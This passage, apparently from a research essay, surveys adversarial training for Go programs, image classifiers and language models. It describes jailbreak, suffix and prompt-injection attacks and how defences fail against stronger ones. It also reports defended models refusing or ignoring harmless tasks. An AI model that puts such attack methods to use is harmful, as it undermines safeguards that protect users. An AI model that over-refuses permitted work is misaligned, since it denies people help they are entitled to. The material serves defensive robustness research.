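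Most of the 9% compute ratio for this last attack comes from training earlier attackers. Anyone who already has one of those attackers needs only the fine-tuning, which took 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day's work for a V100 graphics processor), or 0.7% of the about 41,500 used for KataGo's whole training. The attack was still improving when Tseng and colleagues stopped training it. They did not test the larger networks that KataGo began to release in the same month.

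People can also use these attacks. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, used a big ring to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt. With the previous cyclic attack, Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to win at only 512 visits. The gift attack worked for Pelrine only when KataGo hardly searched.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence replaced hand-written positions with a series of trained attackers. Tseng and colleagues started from the undefended 2022 network and the original cyclic attacker. In each of nine rounds, they trained the defender with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. When its win rate stopped rising, they froze the defender and fine-tuned the attacker to beat it.

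At 256 visits, each version of the defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it was training on. With at least 16 visits, it could typically beat all the earlier attackers too, but with only 4, every version remained easy to beat. The defender's training data still included games from every previous round. Tseng and colleagues had not planned this, but it probably prevented the forgetting that had spoiled the robot's fine-tuning.

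Adversarial training made the program somewhat weaker at ordinary Go. When both used the same amount of search, the undefended network beat the final version in 66% of games, though both are clearly superhuman.

The ninth attacker, which the final defender had never played before, won 59% of its games when the defender used 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had trained only against defenders using at most 512. Tseng and colleagues also trained two fresh attackers without access to the intermediate defenders. One started from the same early version that had led to the gift attack, but it learned to build rings again. It lures the defender into a long ring held together by a normally strong pattern of stones, then threatens to split the pattern. The defender repairs the split and loses the whole ring. This attacker won 81% of its games at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096. The other fresh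 attacker, which begins by passing for several moves, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

The 5% compute ratio for the first of these includes KataGo's original training, which was not aimed at resisting attacks. The nine rounds of defence and the eight new attackers trained for them took about 4,400 GPU-days. The fresh attacker took 1,401, almost a third of that. It still needed less compute than the defence, but the gap is much smaller than the 5% ratio implies.

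Some of the attackers in the series had probably got stuck. Those from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against any defender that searched with 16 visits or more, although the ninth attacker later beat the same defenders even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues doubt whether training against the weak ones taught the defender much.

### A different kind of network

The cyclic attack also works on other strong Go programs, nearly all of which appear to use convolutional neural networks. These networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, layer by layer. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which might fail for large groups. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so it might avoid this mistake.

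Tseng and colleagues used self-play, without adversarial training, to train the first Go program of professional strength built on a vision transformer. The program won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic attacker, without new training, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, even though it loses to amateurs. After fine-tuning, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. The fine-tuning took 409 GPU-days, nearly three quarters of the 563 used to train the transformer.

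One small test shows how closely the weakness is tied to the ring. Tseng and colleagues set up a ring on an 11×11 board, in a position that Black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate dropped to 2%, which was about right. The transformer should have had no trouble processing the whole board at once, because the board was so small.

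Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They now suspect self-play. If a program plays only opponents that match its strength and judge positions the same way, they may never punish its mistake about rings, because they make the same mistake.

### How much the defences helped

The program from the nine rounds lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against, but 81% and 91% to the two new attackers at 512 visits. The new attackers searched no more than the earlier ones and had less training than the later attackers in the series. They also built rings, a type of attack the program had already trained against. The program had overfitted to particular versions of this attack instead of learning a general defense. The versions hardly differ to a person, and Tseng and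 colleagues say that anyone who can stop one could almost certainly stop them all.

The defences did make attacks harder. An attacker could win 72% of its games against the original program at ten million visits per move. The best attackers against the hardened networks won 56% and 42% at 65,536 visits, and several others failed at far fewer. One cyclic attacker ended up using nearly the same pattern inside every ring, perhaps because few patterns still worked against the defence. A developer who can run a lot of search per move would be noticeably safer with a hardened program than with the original.

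It is hard to say how much safer extra search makes the programs, because the attackers that failed against high search may only have needed more training. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked even against deep search. The fresh attacker that won 4% at 4,096 visits had stopped improving, but it might have made a similar jump later. The ninth attacker had already beaten the same defender at 65,536 visits. Extra search is also inefficient against the strongest attackers, since the hardened programs needed more of it to beat them than to beat a copy of themselves playing with 512 visits.

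### Too few attacks, or too little learned from each

Tseng and colleagues suggest that the defenders may have failed either because they trained against too few attacks or because they learned too little from each one. Developers would need more efficient ways to generate attacks in the first case, and would have to change the training method in the second.

The compute figures support the first explanation. Learning to resist any fixed attacker took little compute. Over the nine rounds, the defender used 282 GPU-days and the attackers used 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the fourth round the defender needed 8 GPU-days and the attacker 1,195. Tseng and colleagues take this as a sign that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. But nobody knows whether even a hundred attackers would be enough, and at the average of about 570 GPU-days each, training that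 many would take around 57,000 GPU-days, more than KataGo's entire training had used up to May 2024.

The second explanation seems more basic to me. People need to see the ring only once or twice, but the defender from the nine rounds had played against nine attackers that built rings and still lost to the next one. Nine would have been plenty if it had learned as much from each as a person does.

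The defenders did, however, learn something that transferred to an unfamiliar variant of the attack. One of the cyclic attackers that Tseng and colleagues had trained against the December 2023 network took no part in the nine rounds. The defenders got steadily better against it over the first four rounds and then levelled off, and it won only 5% of its games against the final version. But the ninth attacker's skill also transferred to the December 2023 network, which it had never met. It won 66% of its games against that network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096.

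The levelling off could support either explanation. A defender trained in this way may have had little left to learn from further variants of the ring. But three of the next four attackers were the weak ones, so the defender may just have lacked strong opponents. A rerun with strong attackers in every round would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The attackers were also closely related, because each continued from the one before. Tseng and colleagues suggest that population methods such as PSRO might automatically discover attacks like the ring and train the Go program to withstand them, but they did not try this. Resetting the attackers, as AlphaStar's league did with its exploiters, might also add variety, but the evidence from the Go experiments is slight. Of the two attackers that Tseng and colleagues started from the early version, one discovered the gift attack and the other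 built another ring.

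## What happens when only the attack's strength changes

The attackers that beat the hardened Go programs differed from the earlier ones in several ways, including the patterns they built and how long they had trained, so nobody can attribute their success to strength alone. A cleaner test keeps the type of attack fixed and gives the new attacker only more search steps, more text to work with or a more capable model. Researchers first ran such tests on image classifiers, where they can strengthen an attack just by adding steps.

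### One step and many steps on images

The fast gradient sign method and PGD both follow the slope of the defender's loss. If x is the image, y the right label, θ the defender's parameters and L the loss, the one-step attack produces the image

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for every colour value in the image, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. The attack keeps only the sign, so each value moves up or down by the full permitted amount ε. PGD repeats the move with a smaller step α and recalculates the gradient each time:

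$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here Π moves any value outside the permitted range back to the edge of that range. Each step needs another gradient, so training against an N-step attack takes roughly N times as long as ordinary training (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020, *Fast is better than free*). This gives developers a strong incentive to train on the one-step attack.

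The one-step attack works well only if the slope of the loss at the original image holds across the whole permitted range. Suppose an attacker may brighten one pixel by up to 8 levels, and the loss rises until level 4, then falls to almost zero at level 8. The one-step attack goes straight to 8 and fails. PGD with steps of 2 reaches the peak at 4, moves on to 6, then steps back. A defender trained only on the one-step attack can therefore reach a low training loss by giving its loss this shape, while remaining vulnerable to smaller changes.

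Wong and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with several versions of the one-step attack, which could change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 levels. They tested every classifier against PGD with 50 steps and 10 random starting points.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under 50-step PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8, starting from the unaltered image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
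| One step of 8, random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10, random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16, random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

In both versions that failed completely, the attack always pushes colour values to the edge of the permitted range. A step of 16 overshoots from any starting point and gets cut back to the edge. With a random start and a step of 8 or 10, many values stop short of the edge, so the defender also has to handle changes of intermediate size. This attack trained a far more robust defender, even though it looks weaker because it often leaves part of the permitted change unused. The variety of examples an attack produces seems to matter here, as well as the damage each one does.

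Training against a seven-step attack held up against 50 steps and was still the best defence in the table. The digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues held up similarly well against a longer search. Many-step training on images therefore holds up well against longer searches of the same kind, at least when the changes to the image are the same size as in training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues named the collapse of one-step training catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes it as overfitting to the weaker attack; the defender has not memorised its training images. In the paper's experiments, around the 13th pass through the data, accuracy suddenly rose under the one-step attack, on both training and test images, and fell under ten-step PGD. The same happened with a one-step version of a different attack.

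*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examined the collapse in much finer detail. In one run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single pass through the data. Pan then saved the network every 100 batches (a batch is the small group of images used for each update). Between two of these copies, accuracy under PGD dropped from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The direction of the one-step attack had been largely similar to PGD's but became unrelated to it. The one-step attack no longer did any damage, so the network was in effect training on ordinary images.

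The training loss did little to push the network back toward robustness. Pan moved the network's parameters gradually from a robust setting to the collapsed one and recalculated the attack at every point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level throughout, but the defender lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. Gradient descent corrects a drift only if the drift raises the loss, and this drift hardly raised it.

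Other researchers explain the collapse by what the network learns. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) points to features that help tell classes apart but that small changes can disrupt. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. These accounts may all be compatible with Pan's, which describes where the parameters go and why training doesn't bring them back.

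Pan's remedy uses a running average of the parameters, which many developers already keep. In the run above, the averaged network stayed at 44% to 46% accuracy throughout the collapse. After each pass, the developers measure accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images, and if it has dropped more than 8 points below its best, they reset the network to the average. The reset has to happen before the average is damaged too. On one run, with a threshold of 8 points, the defender ended at 50.6% accuracy under a strong set of attacks. A threshold of 10 points triggered the reset one pass later, when the average was already damaged, and the defender ended at 7.9%.

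Pan combined the reset with an improved form of one-step training. Two of four runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. Average accuracy under the strong attacks was 50.45% with the reset, compared with 50.49% for the best many-step method in the comparison, which took about twice as long. These results are encouraging, but the reset was needed in only one of the four runs that used it, and Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also fails on plain one-step training, where the average drifts along with the network.

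After the collapse, the defender's accuracy against a three-step attack rose to 86%, but the ten-step attack broke it. A developer who tested the defender with an attack only slightly stronger than the one used in training would have wrongly concluded that it had become more robust.

### More search against language models

Howe and colleagues ran the largest study of attack strength on language models. They used ten Pythia research models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They turned most of these into classifiers, because a classifier's answer is either right or wrong. The classifiers had six tasks: recognising spam, judging whether a film review is positive, picking the more helpful of two conversations, picking the more harmless of two conversations, checking whether two passwords match, and saying which of two words is longer. A seventh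 task tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refuse harmful requests. On the classification tasks, an attack's success rate is the share of the defender's correct answers that the attack made wrong.

All three main attacks add a short string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of the prompt. The weakest tries random suffixes of 10 tokens until one works or the budget runs out. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) also uses 10 tokens, but it uses the defender's gradients to pick out promising replacements, tests 128 candidates at each step and keeps the best. BEAST builds a 25-token suffix one token at a time, without gradients.

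Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, though, it did better against one model than against another about fifty times smaller. Attack compute had a much more regular effect. Howe and colleagues fitted the success rate ρ as a function of the compute κ:

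$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\,\log_{10}\kappa+b \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}$$

The left side of the second equation is the odds of success. Doubling the compute multiplies the odds by 2ᵃ. For example, an attacker with a 5% success rate that doubled its compute would reach about 9.5% if a were 1, and about 7% if a were 0.5.

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 new examples, added them to a growing pool and trained the defender on 1,000 examples drawn from this pool and from ordinary data. They raised GCG from 8 steps in the first rounds to 64 in the last, because an attack of fixed strength soon hardly ever succeeded. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had dropped from above 90% to below 20%, and with more rounds it fell below 5% for every model size. Even training that used only 0.001% of the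 compute needed to create the model helped a great deal. On spam, it cut an attack's success rate from 50% to under 10%.

Adversarially trained models of every size also resisted GCG with 128 steps, twice the maximum in training. More search still helped the attacker, but the models showed no sign of the sudden failure that occurs in image classifiers after one-step training. Doubling the search is a mild test, however, because someone attacking a deployed model might search a hundred times as hard as the red team did.

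Training on random suffixes gave much less protection against GCG. GCG's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained even less. This is the clearest failure of weak-to-strong transfer in the study, because both attacks can add any 10 tokens to the end of the prompt and differ only in how they search for them. The random attack made at most 2,048 attempts per example in training, while 128 steps of GCG test about 16,000 candidates and use gradients to choose them. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models gained something from learning to expect odd suffixes, and that larger models already needed a more sophisticated attack to learn from.

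Robustness transferred easily in the opposite direction. Defenders trained on GCG resisted BEAST, the weaker attack, roughly in proportion to how well they resisted GCG.

When Howe and colleagues moved the added tokens to 90% of the way through the prompt, large models kept most of their resistance, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens were at the start, no model resisted reliably, although the spam version of this test used only one training run. The models had coped with twice as much search, so a developer who tested only that would have greatly overestimated their robustness.

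### Whether defence keeps up with attack

Howe and colleagues also asked how much compute an attacker needs to reach a success rate of 2% on a single input, and how that amount grows as developers spend more on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results follow roughly straight lines, which correspond to

$$C_{\text{attack}}\;\propto\;C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}$$

The slope s was below 1 for every model size studied. If s were 0.5, for example, developers would have to quadruple the compute they use for adversarial training to double the compute an attacker needs. If both sides double their compute, the attacker gains. The slope was even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

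The attacker's figure is the compute needed to attack one input, while the developers train once to protect the model on all inputs. An attacker who wants to corrupt thousands of inputs needs thousands of times as much compute, so this result doesn't mean that attacking takes less compute than defending in absolute terms.

Larger models also had an advantage over smaller ones, because the same relative amount of training compute forced the attacker to use more compute. Howe and colleagues suggest that, if this trend continued, sufficiently large models would eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. They are extrapolating from classifiers of at most 12 billion parameters. The outcome also depends on the attack, since a faster search would reduce the compute attackers need, and a more efficient way to generate training examples would reduce the compute developers need.

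### Short suffixes in training, long suffixes in use

Attackers can also strengthen a suffix attack by making the suffix longer, which gives the search more tokens to choose. Long suffixes are expensive to produce in training, so it would be useful if short ones were enough. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that the training length needs to grow only with the square root of the length used in the attack:

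$$M_{\text{train}}\;\propto\;\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}$$

If this holds, defending against attacks four times as long requires training on suffixes only twice as long. For example, if training on 10-token suffixes gives adequate protection against 20-token attacks, developers would need to train on 20-token suffixes to get the same protection against 80-token attacks, because √20/10 and √80/20 are both about 0.45.

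The proof concerns a much simpler system than a chatbot. The defender is a transformer with one layer and no non-linear parts. Its prompt contains N worked examples of a linear relationship, and it has to predict the answer for a new case. The attacker adds M further examples and distorts the inputs in each of them by a limited amount. Fu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the defender's expected error:

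$$\text{error}\;\le\;O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^{2}}{M_{\text{train}}^{4}}\right)$$

Here d is the number of values in each example, and the O notation leaves out constant factors. Only the last term depends on the attack's length. Multiplying M_test by 4 multiplies the top of the fraction by 16, and doubling M_train multiplies the bottom by 16, so doing both leaves the bound the same.

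When suffixes are short compared with the prompt, the damage they can do grows with the square of their length. Training on longer suffixes makes this defender rely less on the examples in its prompt, by a factor that also grows with the square of the training length. Because the error is squared, this factor is squared too, which produces the fourth power. The protection therefore grows faster with training length than the damage grows with test length.

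The result assumes that the suffix isn't much longer than the prompt and that the permitted distortion grows with √d. It also assumes that training starts from a particular kind of setting, runs forever and minimises an upper bound on the loss instead of the loss. The result only gives an upper bound on the error, so the real error could follow a different pattern. Even if the last term were zero, the first two would remain.

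Fu and colleagues then tested the idea on five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5). They trained each model with GCG suffixes of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tokens and attacked it with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens, using 100 harmful requests. For GCG, the success rate was strongly correlated with √M_test/M_train in all five models, with coefficients above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate by at least 30% in every setting, even for attacks of 120 tokens. This training took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

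These experiments are good evidence that training on short suffixes helps against longer ones, but weaker evidence for the square root. Under almost any theory, the attack's success rate should rise with the test length and fall with the training length, so a ratio with a different power might fit just as well. To settle this, researchers would have to compare several powers on the same data, or check predictions such as whether training on 10 tokens and testing on 20 gives the same success rate as training on 20 and testing on 80.

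The relation was also less reliable for other suffix attacks. With BEAST and GCQ, another search method, the correlation was significant for only some of the models. Two further attacks hardly ever succeeded after training, so there was little variation in their success rates to explain.

Longer training suffixes made no clear difference against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the harmful request. The table shows success rates for two of the defenders.

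| Suffix length in training | PAIR against Vicuna | PAIR against Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 84% | 71% |
| 5 tokens | 53% | 20% |
| 20 tokens | 42% | 25% |
| 50 tokens | 55% | 26% |

Almost all the benefit came from the shortest suffixes. Strengthening the training attack further improved resistance to longer suffixes but had no measurable added benefit against this different type of attack. However, training against a stronger attack of one type sometimes helps against another, as it did with DeepInception, which hides the request in a fictional scenario. Its success rate against Vicuna fell from 76% to 39% with training on 5-token suffixes, 15% with 10 tokens and zero with 20.

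### Attackers weaker or stronger than the defender

When the attacker is a language model, developers can strengthen it by using a more capable model. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured the effect of doing this across more than 600 pairs of attacker and defender. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so they would agree to act as attackers, then tested them against 29 defenders using four jailbreak methods, including PAIR. The success rate for each pair is the share of 50 harmful requests on which the best method succeeded within 25 attempts.

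They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. If the attacker scores a and the defender scores t, both as fractions, the capability gap is

$$\delta=\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For each defender, they fitted a straight line to the logit of the success rate, which makes the success rate itself an S-shaped curve. The median line across defenders was

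$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{success rate})=1.73\,\delta-0.79$$

According to this line, an attacker that scores 62% would succeed on about 68% of requests against a defender that scores 40%, 31% against one that also scores 62%, and 9% against one that scores 80%. The curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 models also predicted results well for leading closed models, all of which were more capable than every attacker in the study.

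Panfilov and colleagues did no adversarial training, so they didn't test whether resistance learned from a weak attacker holds against a strong one. Their results do show that an unchanged attacker will succeed less often as defenders become more capable, even if nobody has trained the defenders against it. Developers who keep the same attacker might then credit their adversarial training with an improvement that would disappear against a more capable one. On the median line, an attacker whose capability is one logit unit higher has 5.6 times the odds of success, so a success rate of 5% would become about 23%.

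Nobody knows whether adversarial training makes this curve less steep or only shifts it. Four exceptions suggest that safety training can have a large effect. These early Llama models were far more robust than their test scores predicted, even against much more capable attackers. Three belong to the Llama 2 family, which is known to refuse some harmless requests. Panfilov and colleagues think the fourth, Llama 3 8B, had probably gone through adversarial training. Later Llama models returned to the general trend.

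MMLU-Pro is also an imperfect measure of attack strength. Attackers' success was more closely related to their scores on social-science questions than to their scores on science and engineering questions, which may mean that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge. A small model trained specifically to attack could be much stronger than its score implies. Panfilov and colleagues' prediction that human attackers will become less effective as models improve has the same problem. It assigns human attackers a fixed score of 89.8%, but real attackers learn from one another and develop new methods.

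### Loyal Agents: a new opponent after training

*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether defenders that resist one language model also resist another. The defenders act for a user in situations such as negotiations and complaints, and have to make progress without revealing facts that the other side could exploit, such as the user's budget. The attacker reads the defender's reply, lists the private facts it can infer and continues the conversation. A third model scores the leakage, which is the share of the private information that the attacker could recover, with more damaging facts weighted more heavily. In training, the defender's reward was its usefulness to the user minus half the leakage.

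Huang and colleagues used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the attacker throughout training and kept it fixed. After training, they replaced it with Claude Haiku 4.5, which these defenders had not faced in training.

| Defender | Attacker | Leakage before training | Leakage after training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5 (used in training) | 57.7% | 14.3% | 43.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | Haiku (new) | 54.1% | 16.6% | 37.6 points |
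| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 (used in training) | 37.0% | 3.7% | 33.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Haiku (new) | 33.5% | 6.0% | 27.5 points |

For Qwen3-4B, the reduction against Haiku was 86.5% as large as the reduction against the training attacker, Qwen3.5. For Llama, it was 82.5% as large. Huang and colleagues conclude that the defenders learned general principles about what to reveal. The defense did transfer to a different attacker, but one of similar or slightly lower strength, since Haiku recovered 3.5 to 3.6 points less than Qwen3.5 against the untrained defenders.

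After training, the order reversed, and Haiku recovered over 2 points more than Qwen3.5 from both defenders. This small robustness gap suggests that the defenders learned to withhold what Qwen3.5 in particular was good at spotting, as well as what any attacker might use.

A second experiment comes closer to a weak-to-strong test. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B against Haiku and then tested it against Qwen3.5. Leakage was 37.3%, compared with an average of 19.0% for defenders trained against Qwen3.5 and 57.7% for the untrained model. Training against Haiku, the slightly weaker attacker, reduced leakage only about half as much as training against Qwen3.5. It was not much better than training with no attacker, where the judge checked the replies directly for private facts and leakage was 41.6%.

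That comparison is based on only one training run, and the two attackers were close in strength. Huang and colleagues think Haiku may simply have given the defender less useful feedback. They don't report how the Haiku-trained defender did against Haiku, so it is unclear whether the defender learned little in general or learned to resist Haiku without becoming better at resisting other attackers.

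The leakage scores also understate what a persistent attacker could learn. Huang and colleagues ran the attacker at four temperatures, which control how random its output is, and averaged the results. Each run missed some private facts that others found. Together, the four runs recovered 26% to 39% more facts than any single run, with no change to the attacker or the defender's reply.

### When resistance carries over to a stronger attacker

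Resistance carried over best when the training attack already searched well and the stronger attack only searched for longer. Seven-step PGD and 64-step GCG both followed the gradient and corrected their course, so defenders trained on them could not easily defeat them without also removing many of the weaknesses that a longer search would find. Fu and colleagues' short suffixes probably worked for the same reason, since GCG optimised each one carefully against the current defender.

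Adversarial training failed to protect against stronger attacks when the model could beat the training attack with a shortcut. A classifier can defeat the one-step attack by distorting the slope at a single point, and a language model can defeat random suffixes by learning to ignore most odd strings. Neither shortcut helps much against an attacker that searches for exceptions. In both cases, the defense's success rate in training looks excellent, so developers can detect the problem only by testing with a substantially stronger search.

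For image classifiers, the required strength was modest. A random starting point was often enough to prevent the collapse, and seven steps gave most of the benefit of a much longer search. Nobody has found the equivalent threshold for language models that attack other language models. Finding it would require training a separate defender against each of a series of attackers that differ only in capability, then testing every defender against all the attackers.

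## Language models trained on fixed collections of attacks

Generating new attacks on language models takes a lot of computation. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG takes about 20 minutes on a data-centre processor to generate an attack for a single request against a 7-billion-parameter model. Many developers therefore collect attacks once and train the defender on that collection. The attacks may be strong or weak, but they don't change in response to what the defender learns.

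### How the training works

Meta-SecAlign, a 2025 open defence against prompt injection, is a typical example. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The developers start from ordinary examples, each with an instruction and some data to apply it to. They take the instruction from a second example, wrap it in a fixed attack template and insert it at the start or end of the first example's data. The undefended model then writes a desirable response, y_w, which follows the original instruction as if there were no injection, and an undesirable response, y_l, which follows the injected instruction.

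The developers fine-tune the model to prefer y_w, using a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). The loss on each example is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w)-r(y_l)\,]\big),\qquad \text{where}\quad r(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y\mid x_{\text{inj}})}$$

Here x_inj is the input with the injection, π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the defender being trained gives response y to input x, and π₀ is the same probability for the undefended model. r(y) is positive if training has made response y more likely. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss keeps the defender close to the undefended model to preserve its ordinary abilities.

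Other developers train only on correct responses, or use reinforcement learning to reward the model for resisting attacks. They then usually test the model on attacks similar to those used in training. Meta-SecAlign's developers reported a 2% attack success rate on the ready-made injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools such as email while an attacker tries to make it call the wrong tool.

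### Refusals that look like robustness

A defender can do well on such a test by recognising the form of the training attacks, or by refusing far too much. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, found both problems in StruQ and SecAlign, two predecessors of Meta-SecAlign. They put two harmless exam questions into one prompt and counted how often the model refused each one.

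| Model | Refused the first question | Refused the second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, undefended | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, undefended | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Li and colleagues think the models learned to treat text late in a prompt as an attack, because that is where the training attacks tended to be. The test is hard for these defences, since they are meant to stop a model from obeying extra instructions. But adding a single word that is common in attacks to a harmless prompt also raised false refusals by up to 50%, while similar technical words had no such effect.

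A model can also ignore a legitimate task without openly refusing it. *ReasAlign* (2026) describes a case where a user asked for help with a document that contained both the real task and an injection, and Meta-SecAlign ignored both. An evaluator who counted only successful attacks would score this as a success for the defence.

### R2D2: one optimiser in training, many in testing

R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024 with the HarmBench set of harmful requests, is an early example of training a chat model against a strong attack. Its collection of attacks isn't strictly fixed, because at each of 500 training steps the developers use GCG to slightly improve eight of the 180 attacks against the current model, and every 50 steps they restart a fifth of them. The model learns to give a fixed refusal instead of the harmful response, and also trains on ordinary conversations to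 stay useful. However, all the attacks come from a single optimiser, GCG.

The table compares the result with Zephyr 7B, a model built from the same base without R2D2. Each figure is the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeded.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (used in training) | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN, a genetic search | 75.0% | 17.0% |
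| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP, which follows several lines of rewriting at once | 66.5% | 60.8% |

The model trained with R2D2 was 55 points more robust to GCG than to TAP. R2D2 hardly helped against TAP or PAIR, which both rewrite the request in ordinary prose. It helped a good deal against human jailbreaks and AutoDAN, so the model had learned to do more than recognize GCG's strings.

Some of that wider resistance may have been over-refusal. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) found that R2D2 refused to tell a story when ordered to but agreed when asked politely. It also answered harmful requests when they were phrased politely. The requests in its training data were mostly commands, and the model had partly learned to refuse commands. Common tests of general ability missed the problem because they leave out chat formatting, and R2D2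 refused much more often with that formatting.

Adversarial training on one type of attack can even weaken a model on other inputs. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) used a toy task in which the model must never say "purple". Ordinary safety training carried over well to French prompts and the French word for purple. After further adversarial training on one type of attack, the model did worse in French, although that training also included normal prompts.

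### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues proposed a much cheaper method, also in 2024. Before a language model processes a prompt, it converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Their attack keeps the tokens and shifts the embeddings:

$$E(v_1)+\delta_1,\;\dots,\;E(v_n)+\delta_n,\qquad \lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

Here E(v_i) is the embedding of the i-th token, δ_i is the attacker's shift to it, and ε is the largest shift allowed. Embeddings can change by tiny amounts, as pixels can, so PGD finds a damaging shift in ten steps. The shifted embeddings generally don't match any real token, so nobody could type them. The list of harmful requests stays fixed, but the developers recalculate the shifts against the current model throughout training.

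Surprisingly, resistance to these impossible inputs carried over to real text. Across five small models, the training substantially lowered the average success of GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. In the same test, PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against the trained Zephyr model and 40% against R2D2, which took more than 299 times as much computation to train. Fine-tuning on the same data without the attacks did not make the models more robust, so the improvement came from the attacks. But PAIR still often succeeded against two of the five models, and the test used only 40 requests.

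Researchers still build on continuous adversarial training, but on its own it has not held up against every newer attack. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) re-tested a slightly modified version of it, along with several later defences, on 100 harmful requests. The tests included two newer attacks, Best-of-N and Inpainting. Best-of-N tries many random variations of a prompt. Inpainting starts from a harmful response and has another language model fill in natural prompts that might lead to it. The figures are for Llama 3 8B, and the last column shows the compliance score on XSTest, a test for exaggerated refusals, where higher is better.

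| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Continuous | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| MixAT, combining text and embedding attacks | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| Saved inpainting prompts | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| Saved inpainting prompts plus continuous | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

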